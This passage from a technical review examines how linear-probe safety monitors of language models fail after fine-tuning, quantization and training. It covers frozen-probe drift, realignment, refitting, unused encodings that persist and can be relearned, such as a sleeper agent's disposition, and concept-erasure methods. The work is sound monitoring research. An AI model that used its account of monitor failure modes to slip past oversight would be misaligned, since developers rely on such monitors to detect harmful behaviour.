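The shift moves the average harmful prompt from 1.5 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.5 below it. The monitor then catches only 31% of harmful prompts, but it still ranks prompts as well as before, and lowering the threshold by two standard deviations fully restores its performance. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* attributes its frozen probe's failure to this kind of shift, in which harmful completions crossed the fixed boundary while the two classes stayed separable.

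The last row matches the 60° rotation in both frozen columns, so only a refitted probe can distinguish a representation that has rotated by 60° from one that has lost half its separation. Real training can rotate a representation and reduce its separation at the same time, which is the most likely explanation for the decline Ravulapalli and Chadha saw in both probes during the code-reward run.

### Safety monitors after a model update

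The largest test of frozen probes so far is Duan's benchmark, which covers changes that developers routinely make to a finished model. Duan fitted linear probes for four monitors on two small open assistants, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Three monitors detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and the fourth, the "refusal-compliance" monitor, distinguishes unsafe prompts from prompts that only look unsafe. Each monitor has probes at six layers, with five versions per layer fitted on different random samples of the training prompts. Duan then applied twelve updates to the models and scored the unchanged probes on the updated models' activations. The full design has 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells, but only 2,520 could be tested because some quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available.

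| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

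Merged LoRA folds the trained add-on into the model's weights, and QLoRA trains the add-on on top of a quantized model.

The cell counts overstate the independent evidence. The five versions of each probe share most of their training prompts, and merged LoRA is almost the same model as LoRA, so nearly the same cells fail in both. The fine-tuning results rest on four add-ons per model. Even so, the contrast with quantization is too large for this overlap to explain. It appears in both models and persists when Duan varies the cutoff for a large drop between 0.03 and 0.07.

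Duan attributes the contrast to the fact that quantization is meant to preserve the function the network computes, while fine-tuning isn't. That can't be the whole reason, because a rotated network computes the same function and still breaks the probe. The probe more likely survives because ordinary quantization leaves each weight close to its old value, which keeps the activations close too. *QuaRot*, however, is a quantization method that rotates the residual stream before lowering the precision, so a frozen probe should fail on a model compressed with it. Multiplying the probe's weights by the same rotation would restore it.

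The four monitors fared very differently:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change | Large drops | Equivalent rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 47° |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 28° |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 28° |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 23° |

The last column is a rough calculation from the drift model, not a result from Duan. It gives the angle at which a probe with the median starting AUC would lose the median amount. The medians include the quantized models, so the angles for fine-tuning alone would be larger.

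By this measure, three of the monitors drifted about equally, and they had large drops at different rates mostly because some probes were better to begin with. A 45° rotation lowers an AUC of 0.993 to 0.958, which doesn't count as a large drop, but it lowers an AUC of 0.848 to 0.766, which does. The personal-information monitor, however, seems more fragile than the rest. Duan suggests that it relies on fine details of the text, which may occupy directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions also had training aimed at how the model handles personal information.

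The AUC can understate the damage to a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. For the high-stakes monitor, the share of positive prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points, though its AUC barely moved. These figures are noisy because each test set contained at most about 150 negative prompts, so a 1% rate corresponds to at most one or two false alarms.

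Median recovery on refitting was 98%, which indicates that the frozen probes failed mostly because the representations had moved. The median doesn't rule out exceptions, so a few of the 42 refitted monitors may have lost information as well.

### Undoing the drift without labels

Another test follows from the drift model. If an affine map moved the activations, a second affine map should move them back, and the frozen probe should work again. To find the second map, a researcher runs the same prompts, which need no harmfulness labels, through both versions of the model and fits a matrix *M* and a vector *n* so that *M* *h*ₜ + *n* is as close as possible to *h*₀. The frozen probe then scores the mapped activations.

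Duan tried this on 216 cells, fitting one map per model, update and layer on separate prompts. In 105 cells the frozen probe needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, of which 51 belonged to the personal-information monitor, 27 to harmfulness, 24 to high stakes and 9 to refusal-compliance. The criterion was lenient, since a cell counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or ended above 0.70, but the typical repair was close to complete. The personal-information monitor's AUC was 0.855 before the update and 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment. For harmfulness, it was 0.951 before and 0.954 to 0.958 after.

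As controls, Duan replaced the fitted map with a random rotation and, separately, fitted the map on shuffled pairs, matching each new activation with the old activation from a different prompt. Both controls made the probes perform much worse than using no map. The repair therefore depends on how the two models represent the same prompt.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found the same pattern in models during training. Probes fitted at one checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. Probes moved between models trained from different random starting points also recovered no information in any of the six pairs. Yet an affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored full performance in all nine cases.

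Dingeto then restricted the map to see what kind of movement had occurred. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so "rotation" describes only part of the drift. Full recovery also needed stretching or skewing, in between 16 and 64 dimensions, while corrections limited to one or four dimensions recovered almost nothing. The one-half figure is tentative for checkpoint studies, because only one of the three pairs Dingeto analysed this way compares an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model. The other two compare separately trained models.

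The probe decayed quickly here, but Maruyama and Pace found that a harmfulness direction from step 1,000 worked throughout the rest of pretraining. Much of the difference may come from the tasks. Dingeto's sandbox models are tiny, and their activations hold arbitrary details, such as which of 20 names a story mentions, whereas Maruyama and Pace's harmful prompts contained telltale words.

### What a successful realignment proves

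The realigned score is

*w*₀ · (*M* *h*ₜ + *n*) + *c*₀ = (*M*ᵀ*w*₀) · *h*ₜ + (*w*₀ · *n* + *c*₀)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the new activations. If this probe predicts the property on held-out prompts, the information is still present in linear form. A refitted probe with high held-out accuracy shows the same thing.

Realignment and refitting are closely related. If the researcher fits the map by ordinary least squares, the realigned probe is exactly the probe one would get by training on the new activations with the old probe's raw scores as the labels. This gives realignment one advantage, because it is fitted to match whatever the old probe was reading, while a refitted probe can learn any feature that predicts the original labels, including one that was absent at the old checkpoint. But realignment also preserves the old probe's mistakes. If a harmfulness probe actually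 detected the word "bomb", it will still detect that word after a perfect realignment.

A failed realignment is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the map may be poorly estimated. A full linear map between 4,096-dimensional activations has almost 17 million coefficients, and a few thousand prompts can't determine them without heavy regularization. The activations may also have changed in a way that an affine map can't capture. Before concluding that the information is gone, a researcher should refit the probe on labeled activations from the new checkpoint.

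Neither method shows that the model uses the information. Realignment would perfectly recover even the unused harmfulness value in the two-number network. Dingeto reports a similar case in a trained model, where probes read some content reliably but replacing the activation that held it changed behavior by only about 0.003. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models can judge negated statements. Probes decoded the truth at or near the ceiling in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it until post-training. A developer who fitted a truth probe to one of those base models and realigned it after post-training might see the same excellent score before and after, and so miss that the model had started to answer correctly.

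### When refitted probes fail too

Dingeto also produced a clear case of lost information. The project studied systems that describe an activation in words and then try to reconstruct it from the description. One proposed improvement was to train the model itself so that its activations moved closer to their reconstructions. This training destroyed the details that probes had been able to read. Freshly fitted probes lost accuracy along with the old ones at every strength of the objective that Dingeto tried, so realignment could not help. A reconstruction keeps only part of an activation, and pulling activations toward it shrinks the rest, as a flattening matrix *A* does.

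The model predicted text equally well throughout, so the loss can stay the same whether the representation has only rotated or has lost information at the layer in question.

A second experiment shows loss under ordinary fine-tuning. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with extra linear classifiers that rewarded it for keeping 64 chosen words easy to read from a middle layer. Fresh probes then detected two groups of those words with AUCs of 0.983 and 0.992. Dingeto removed the classifiers and continued training on ordinary text, refitting the probes at each snapshot:

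| Steps without the classifiers | First group of words | Second group of words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| 250 | 0.827 | 0.849 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 | 0.823 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 | 0.812 |

A comparison model that never had the classifiers stayed at about 0.77 and 0.79. Most of the added decodability was gone after 250 steps. Each measurement used new probes, so drift can't explain the loss. The decline was the same when the new text came from the original training distribution, so unfamiliar data was not the cause either. The result comes from a single run and concerns only linear decodability.

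Information that the model acquired in ordinary pretraining may last much longer. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each hidden symbol has several equivalent spellings, then fine-tuned them on text that omitted some of the spellings. The models soon stopped producing the omitted spellings but still represented them almost exactly like the surviving ones. The representations diverged only after orders of magnitude more steps.

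Luo and colleagues attribute this late change to noise that builds up over many small weight updates. They infer this from how the timing depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Steps in a consistent direction cover a distance proportional to their number, so halving the learning rate doubles the time needed to cover a given distance. Random steps partly cancel, so the distance grows only with the square root of their number, and halving the learning rate quadruples the time. The deleted spellings vanished from the output on the timescale expected of consistent steps, while the representations decayed on the timescale expected of random ones. Adding a penalty that pulled the weights back toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay. The representation a probe reads can therefore keep changing long after the model's behavior has settled.

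### Truth probes in fine-tuned models

A frozen probe can also measure changes in a model's beliefs, assuming that the direction that encodes truth stays fixed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used a probe this way on models fine-tuned on synthetic documents that portray an alternate reality with invented companies and AI systems. It compared fine-tuning the finished assistant directly with "grafting", which means fine-tuning the base model and adding the resulting weight change to the assistant. The study fitted a truth probe on the unmodified assistant, using statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts, then used it to score claims that various people, companies and objects exist.

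On Qwen3-14B, the frozen probe separated real entities from fictional and made-up ones with an AUC of 0.84 before fine-tuning. The average AUC fell to 0.75 in the grafted models and to 0.65 in the directly fine-tuned ones. On plain true and false statements, the same probe's score fell only slightly, from 1.000 to between 0.968 and 0.985 in the directly fine-tuned models. This looks like good evidence that the probe still worked and that the models' beliefs about the entities had changed.

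The check on plain statements is a weak test for drift, because the probe's AUC on them had saturated. Suppose true and false plain statements start six noise standard deviations apart. A 60° rotation halves that distance but lowers the AUC only from 1.000 to 0.983. The same rotation would lower the AUC for entities from 0.84 to 0.69, so drift alone could produce much of the observed pattern. Other evidence points to changed beliefs. In fill-in-the-blank questions, the directly fine-tuned models gave Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, compared with 3% for the unmodified model. But the probe results can't show how much of the fall came from changed beliefs and how much from drift. Refitting the truth probe on the fine-tuned models, with the same plain statements, would help separate them.

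The frozen probe sometimes improved. After a further round of supervised training, which taught the Qwen models to hide their new quirks, the AUC for entities rose to about 0.91, higher than on the model the probe was trained on. This can happen because the probe was never trained on claims about existence. Its direction was not the best one for those claims to begin with, so drift could improve the alignment as well as worsen it. On Llama-3.3-70B the AUC changed little. It was 0.84 in the unmodified model, 0.83 after grafting and 0.82 after direct fine-tuning.

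### Probes that last for a million steps

The most durable frozen probes so far are those of Liu and colleagues, which predict whether a model will solve a given problem. A probe fitted at step 200,000 of OLMo3-7B's pretraining had an average AUC of 0.764 there and 0.751 at the final checkpoint, more than a million steps later. On Apertus-8B, another open model, a probe fitted at step 400,000 fell from 0.781 to 0.743 at the final checkpoint, step 2,627,000. A probe fitted on that final checkpoint scored 0.786, about 0.04 higher than the frozen one.

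Each of these probes is a small transformer that takes in activations from every layer of the model. A linear version averaged only 0.581 on the checkpoint where Liu and colleagues fitted it, so there was hardly any linear signal to follow to later checkpoints. The larger probe's flexibility alone doesn't explain why it transfers, because it first multiplies the activations by fixed matrices, and a large rotation would scramble the result just as it does for a linear probe. The old probes' success is therefore evidence that the activations kept roughly the same layout from step 200,000 onward. The score of another design, which attaches a trained LoRA add-on to the model and reads off a prediction, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same period. Liu and colleagues think the add-on was fitted to particular weights and became outdated as those weights changed.

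They conclude that the link between internal states and success is an "invariant property" of the architecture. A simpler explanation is that the probe mostly detects hard questions. Questions that are hard for the model at step 200,000 are usually still among the harder ones at the end of training, so a probe that predicted difficulty from the wording would keep its AUC without measuring anything about the model's ability.

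One of Liu and colleagues' own tests supports this. They added random noise to the weights of the step-800,000 checkpoint, which cut its actual average score from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe's predicted average fell only from 0.516 to 0.456, less than a third of the actual decline, but it still ranked the questions well, with its AUC staying at 0.76. A classifier given only the text of each question would show how much of that 0.76 comes from question difficulty alone.

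## Why a refitted probe can stay accurate on information the model has stopped using

Refitting corrects for drift, but a refitted probe's score stays high as long as a linear classifier can read the property, whether or not any later layer uses it. Real training adjusts nearly every weight at every step, so it isn't obvious why an unused encoding would survive, as harmfulness did in the two-number network. A model with just two weights illustrates one reason.

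### The gradient disappears with the reader

Let *x* be +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The weight *e* writes the property into the activation, and the weight *a* reads it back out (*a* no longer stands for the "bomb" slot):

activation: *h* = *e* · *x*  
output: *y* = *a*(*e* · *x*)

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss *L* changes with that weight. By the chain rule:

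∂*L*/∂*e* = (∂*L*/∂*y*) · *a* · *x*  
∂*L*/∂*a* = (∂*L*/∂*y*) · *e* · *x*

The gradient on *e* is proportional to *a*. If later training brings *a* to zero, the gradient on *e* is also zero for any task, so the task loss does not remove the encoding. The output then no longer depends on harmfulness, but a refitted probe still separates the two classes perfectly.

For this to happen, *a* has to reach zero before *e* does. Suppose a new stage of training penalizes any dependence on harmfulness, with *L* = ½*y*². Shrinking either weight would satisfy it. A theorem by Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, settles which one goes. If training takes infinitely small steps, the sum of the squared weights entering a neuron minus the sum of the squared weights leaving it never changes. Here that means *e*² − *a*² is constant, so the outcome depends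 on the starting values:

| Start | End | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 2, *a* = 1 | *e* = 1.73, *a* = 0 | Stays perfect |
| *e* = 1, *a* = 2 | *e* = 0, *a* = 1.73 | Falls to chance |
| *e* = 1.5, *a* = 1.5 | Both approach 0 together | Declines, but later than the output |

All three models learn to ignore harmfulness, so they end up behaving the same way, but their probe scores differ. In the last row, the output is the product of two shrinking weights, so when the output has fallen to 4% of its original size, the encoding is still at 20%.

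Du and colleagues point out that networks with small starting weights keep their layers roughly balanced, which is closest to the last row. Their theorem covers all of a neuron's weights together, though, not just those that serve one property. It also doesn't cover Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which takes steps of roughly equal size however small the gradient is. With equal steps, the first row would end at *e* = 1 and *a* = 0, so the encoding would lose half its size but still be present when its reader reached zero.

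### How slowly weight decay works

Most training runs also use weight decay, which multiplies each weight by 1 − *ηλ* at every step, where *η* is the learning rate and *λ* the decay coefficient. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical *λ* for large language models. With a learning rate of 0.0003, an encoding that receives no gradient shrinks by 0.003% per step and has a half-life of ln 2/(*ηλ*), or about 23,000 steps. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) describes the weights as a moving average of past updates, which here reaches back about 1/(*ηλ*), or 33,000, steps.

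A smaller encoding isn't necessarily harder to read, because a refitted probe can make up for smaller activations with larger weights. The score falls only when noise from the rest of the activation becomes comparable to the gap between the classes. Suppose each class average starts six noise standard deviations from the boundary, and the noise stays the same:

| Steps since the model stopped reading the property | Distance from the boundary | Refitted AUC |
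|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.000 |
| 23,000 | 3 | 1.000 |
| 46,000 | 1.5 | 0.983 |
| 69,000 | 0.75 | 0.856 |
| 92,000 | 0.375 | 0.702 |

These figures are only illustrative. Learning rates usually fall during a run, and at a tenth of the rate the half-life is 231,000 steps. But in a real model, the weights that produce the harmfulness encoding also serve other functions, and updates for those functions can damage the encoding long before weight decay does.

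Weight decay can remove a superseded solution if training continues long enough. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes networks learning group operations, a generalized form of arithmetic. One network first memorized its training examples, then built a general solution between epochs 2,200 and 87,000. Weight decay removed the memorized solution only after that. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) found that small transformers learning modular addition took much longer to reach the general solution when weight decay was weaker.

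### Other reasons the information stays

In the two-weight model, the encoding survives because training does not change it. Information can also survive because training maintains it for another purpose. For example, a model has to represent the topic of a request about explosives to write a relevant reply, and a probe can predict harmfulness fairly well from the topic. If the model stops refusing such requests, it still has to represent their topic to answer them. Gradients therefore continue to maintain that representation, and the refitted harmfulness probe keeps much of its accuracy.

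The information may also come directly from the prompt. Layers add to the residual stream, so what the token embeddings put there stays until a later layer cancels it. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, measured how much of a probe's score doesn't depend on training the model. They gave eight language models text descriptions of engineering sketches and fitted linear probes to predict whether each sketch had too few, enough or too many constraints to fix its shape. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight and is about 0.33 for random guessing. The probes scored between 0.718 and 0.739 on the pretrained models, and between 0.676 and 0.690 on copies with random weights. A refitted probe for this property could therefore start near 0.68 at step 0 and stay there without the model ever using the information.

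Pretraining mattered more for relations between two shapes, such as "parallel" or "tangent", where it added 0.174 to 0.220 to the probe's score. The models still made poor use of what they had learned. When Liang and colleagues had the models choose the relation themselves, the models scored 0.028 to 0.344, while probes scored 0.683 to 0.725 on the same pairs.

Information can also be left over from an earlier stage of training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then fitted probes on separate sentences to tell past tense from present. For one network design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense data and 82.9% after training on the same amount of mixed-tense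 data.

Most of the information about tense came from the networks' word embeddings, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same design on the full dataset starting from random embeddings, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%. The information about tense had therefore survived a stage of training that didn't require it.

Tense never varied in the past-tense data, so training put little pressure on the networks to suppress it. In a second experiment, the irrelevant property did vary: the task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and the letter *c* appeared at random in half of the strings. Probes still detected the *c* well above chance. They did so less well in smaller networks, which suggests that spare capacity helps useless information persist.

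### When the probe reads several copies

A model may store a property more than once. Suppose harmfulness is encoded in two parts of the activation with independent noise, and each part separates the classes by three standard deviations. A probe that reads both parts has an AUC of 0.999. If the model's output depends only on the first part and training removes that part, a refitted probe can still read the second, and its AUC drops only to 0.983. Few readers would notice so small a drop, even though the model has lost all the harmfulness information it was using.

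The model might instead switch from the first copy to the second. It would still use information about harmfulness, but a researcher who deleted only the first copy would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped using it.

*Decodability is Not Causality* gives direct evidence that a probe can combine parts that affect the output with parts that barely affect it. The study examined a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. It ranked the features by their alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common.

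Deleting 16 of the shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 flipped it on 27%. Deleting equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random sets of the same size flipped 1%. But deleting the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as deleting the shared ones.

The selection explains part of this contrast, because a feature had to affect the output to count as shared. It can't explain all of it, since the 16 features ranked highest for the output alone flipped only 5.4% of answers. The contrast was also weaker when features were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the rest, with shared features flipping 12.2% and probe-only ones 8.5%. Deleting the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1%, so the model did use some of what the probe read. The study covers one layer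 of one finished model, so it doesn't show whether the features that hardly matter now mattered earlier in training.

### What happened to the deleted grammar rules

Luo and colleagues followed models across checkpoints in their grammar experiment. Each spelling is a rule of the grammar, and the fine-tuning data left out half of the rules. The models stopped producing the omitted spellings long before their representations of those spellings decayed.

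At each checkpoint, they refitted a linear probe to identify a hidden symbol, using only sequences that followed the surviving rules. They then tested it on sequences that spelled the symbol with a deleted rule. A high score means that the model still encodes the deleted and surviving spellings in the same way. The score eventually fell, which means that this shared encoding broke down, but an ordinary refitted probe, fitted on the deleted spellings, might still have recovered the symbol.

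The model also hadn't stopped using the deleted rules altogether. It no longer generated text with them, but when they appeared in its context, it still predicted the next token almost as well as possible until the representations decayed. This case therefore doesn't show that a probe can stay accurate on information the model has stopped using entirely.

The encoding also survived for a different reason than in the two-weight model. The fine-tuning text never contained the deleted spellings, so no gradient acted directly on their encoding, whether or not the model used it. To check that noise caused the eventual decay, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The share of deleted rules in the output then leveled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

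The effect of weight decay roughly matched the half-life calculation. When noise would have taken longer than 1/(*ηλ*) steps to lower the probe's accuracy, weight decay lowered it after roughly 1/(*ηλ*) steps. Otherwise, noise lowered it first.

The delay was far shorter in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on mixed English and French text, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, and its representations of French sentences deteriorated soon after. The time scale of weight decay, 1/(*ηλ*), is about 167,000 steps at the learning rate and weight decay they used, and the same pattern appeared without weight decay. So the half-life is a poor guide to how long a real encoding will last, presumably because French and English share weights that fine-tuning keeps changing. In two larger code-writing models, the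 gap between behavior and representation appeared in only some of the cases tested.

### Preference training and toxic neurons

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known case of training that bypasses a feature without removing it. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear probe to GPT-2 medium that identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy, and used the probe's direction to find neurons that add toxic content to the residual stream. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred continuations more likely relative to rejected ones. The model's average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

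The toxic neurons' weights hardly changed. Small changes across earlier layers shifted the activations so that they triggered those neurons less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. This shows that training can suppress a behavior while leaving the neurons that produce it largely intact, though the evidence concerns weights and neurons, not refitted probe scores.

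Their explanation, that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by quieting toxic neurons, turned out to be too simple. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activity after DPO, leaving the other neurons as they were before DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts spread across the other neurons, including many that push the output away from toxicity. Amplifying seven neurons therefore shows that they can still produce toxic text, but not that quieting them was the main way DPO reduced toxicity. Yang and colleagues also found that the neurons' output weights had barely changed, so the conclusion that DPO bypasses toxic features without removing them still stands.

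### Unused, or held in reserve?

A finding that a model doesn't use some information applies only to the prompts and outputs tested. A harmfulness encoding with no effect on ordinary requests might still affect the reply to a jailbreak, or the answer when a user asks whether a request is harmful. Judging only by what it wrote, Luo and colleagues' model seemed not to use the deleted rules, but the test with deleted rules in the context showed that it did.

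No finite set of prompts can prove that a model never uses a piece of information. The claim is more convincing if a researcher tests the prompts and outputs most likely to depend on the property, including direct questions about it. If deleting the property changes none of the outputs more than deleting a random subspace does, it is reasonable to call the information unused for those prompts and outputs. The bracket-sequence experiments in the next section use this kind of test.

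Information that has no effect now may also be in reserve, so that a little training would bring it back into use. In the two-weight model, the gradient on *a* is proportional to *e*, so a large surviving encoding lets the reader grow back quickly. This suggests checking for reserved information by retraining the model. If it relearns the behavior much faster than a comparable model that never had it, the old information was probably still available.

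Luo and colleagues ran this test on their bilingual model. After 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning, the model relearned French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, relearning French took nearly as long as teaching it to a model trained only on English. The English-only model is a better comparison than a randomly initialized one, because knowing English makes French easier to learn.

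But slow relearning doesn't prove the information is gone. In the grammar experiment, relearning began to take longer while the probe's accuracy was still close to 1, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and retraining had to undo that first. Until the representations decayed, the model still relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than a new network learned them. This part of the experiment used only one training seed.

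Fast relearning can also mislead if the new examples are enough to teach the task from scratch. Liang and colleagues substantially improved three models' answers by fine-tuning them on only 400 labeled pairs of shapes. To control for new learning, they trained other classifiers on the same 400 pairs, using only the numbers in the sketch descriptions. Without a control like this, a researcher can't tell whether fine-tuning taught the model something new or connected its output to information it already had.

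For a dangerous disposition such as a sleeper agent's, information the model still encodes but doesn't use is nearly as worrying as information it does use, because a small amount of further training could make the model use it again. A developer should therefore run the relearning test even if deleting the information doesn't change the model's current behavior.

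## Removing the information to test whether the model needs it

If deleting the harmfulness information from a model's activations barely changes how often it refuses, the model probably didn't need that information. This inference fails if the information is still there after the deletion, which is often the case with the simplest deletion method.

### Deleting one direction

Let *w* be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one. Single-direction ablation replaces every activation *h* with

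*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

With *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (2, 1), the amount along *w* is 2, so *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The old probe now gives every prompt the same score. Researchers often take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that it used the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it didn't.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) uses a two-number example to show why neither conclusion follows. Suppose a model writes a binary property *y* twice, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the fitted probe uses the first number. Ablating that number gives *h*′ = (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a refitted probe can read *y* from the second number just as accurately. If the later layers use the first number, the model's accuracy drops sharply even though *y* is still available. If they use the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though the model depends on *y* completely.

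If a probe weighted both numbers equally, deleting its direction, (1, 1), would remove both copies of the information. Real probes give more weight to the less noisy copy. Suppose harmful prompts average +1 on both numbers and harmless prompts average −1, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.5 on the first number and 1 on the second. The best linear probe weights the first number four times as heavily as the second and has an AUC of 0.999. If we delete its direction and refit, the new probe still has an AUC of 0.85. Deleting the direction that joins the two class averages, (1, 1), lowers the AUC of every linear probe to 0.5.

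Ablation also sets the component along *w* to zero, which may be far from its usual value. If that component is about 5 on every prompt, ablation shifts every activation by about 5, and the shift alone may disrupt the model. Subtracting only the component's deviation from its average avoids this shift.

### Erasing until no linear probe works

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats the deletion until nothing linear is left:

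1. Fit a linear classifier for the property.
2. Project its direction out of all the activations.
3. Fit a new classifier on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

For a two-class property, each round of INLP removes one direction, at right angles to those already removed. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to word embeddings that encoded gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered the gender label 85% of the time. Since a transformer's later layers are also nonlinear, they may be able to use information that INLP leaves behind.

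INLP can also remove too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) finds that a probe gives some weight to features that merely correlate with the property, even in a setup designed to prevent this. Deleting a harmfulness probe's directions might therefore delete some of the information that identifies a request as being about weapons. The model could then refuse less often because it no longer recognizes the topic.

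### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether BERT, an early transformer language model, needs grammatical information to predict words. They erased a property from BERT's activations, ran the rest of the model, and compared its word predictions with those it made before the erasure. One control deleted the same number of random directions, to show how much damage any deletion of that size does. Another gave the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrained the part after the erasure. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to account for the damage.

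In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy was 94.1%. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy to 61.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Restoring the part-of-speech labels raised it to 97.3%. A probe detected where phrases start with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% from guessing the most common label, but erasing that information slightly improved word prediction. BERT encoded phrase boundaries at that layer but apparently didn't need them there to predict the word.

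The size of the INLP deletions makes some of these results hard to interpret. Erasing coarse part of speech removed 264 of BERT's 768 directions, and erasing syntactic roles removed 738. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the tests with INLP and two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. The next subsection describes LEACE. The accuracies below are percentages, and accuracy before any deletion was 94.1%.

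| Property | INLP directions | After INLP | After random | LEACE directions | After LEACE | After random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In the first two rows, random deletion did more damage than INLP, but INLP had removed so many directions that no control of the same size could be informative. The first control deleted 779 independent random directions, which fill a 768-dimensional space, so it left nothing, and the second left almost nothing. With LEACE, erasing the property did more damage than random deletion in all three cases. The estimated damage from losing coarse part-of-speech information was also smaller, at 4 percentage points instead of 21, so the amount of "use" a study reports depends heavily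 on the erasure method.

### Erasing with one formula

*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", replaces the repeated fitting with a closed-form solution. It relies on a theorem that linear predictors can't beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same average activation. Convex losses include cross-entropy, which researchers normally use to fit logistic probes. Making the average harmful activation equal the average harmless one is therefore enough to prevent any such probe from predicting harmfulness better than a constant guess.

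Let *δ* be the difference between those averages, *m* the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their components vary together. For two classes and an invertible Σ, the LEACE formula reduces to:

*w* = Σ⁻¹*δ*  
*h*′ = *h* − [*w* · (*h* − *m*) / (*w* · *δ*)] *δ*

The vector *w* has the same direction as a standard linear probe (a linear discriminant). Single-direction ablation both measures and subtracts the signal along *w*, so some of the difference between the averages remains. LEACE measures along *w* but subtracts along *δ*, which cancels the difference exactly. Mean projection, the other gentle method that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested, measures and subtracts along *δ*. It also cancels the difference but generally changes the activations more than LEACE does. In the noisy two-number example, the mean squared change is 2.6 for mean projection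 and 2.4 for LEACE, which is the smallest possible for this kind of erasure.

To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the probe performing better than chance.

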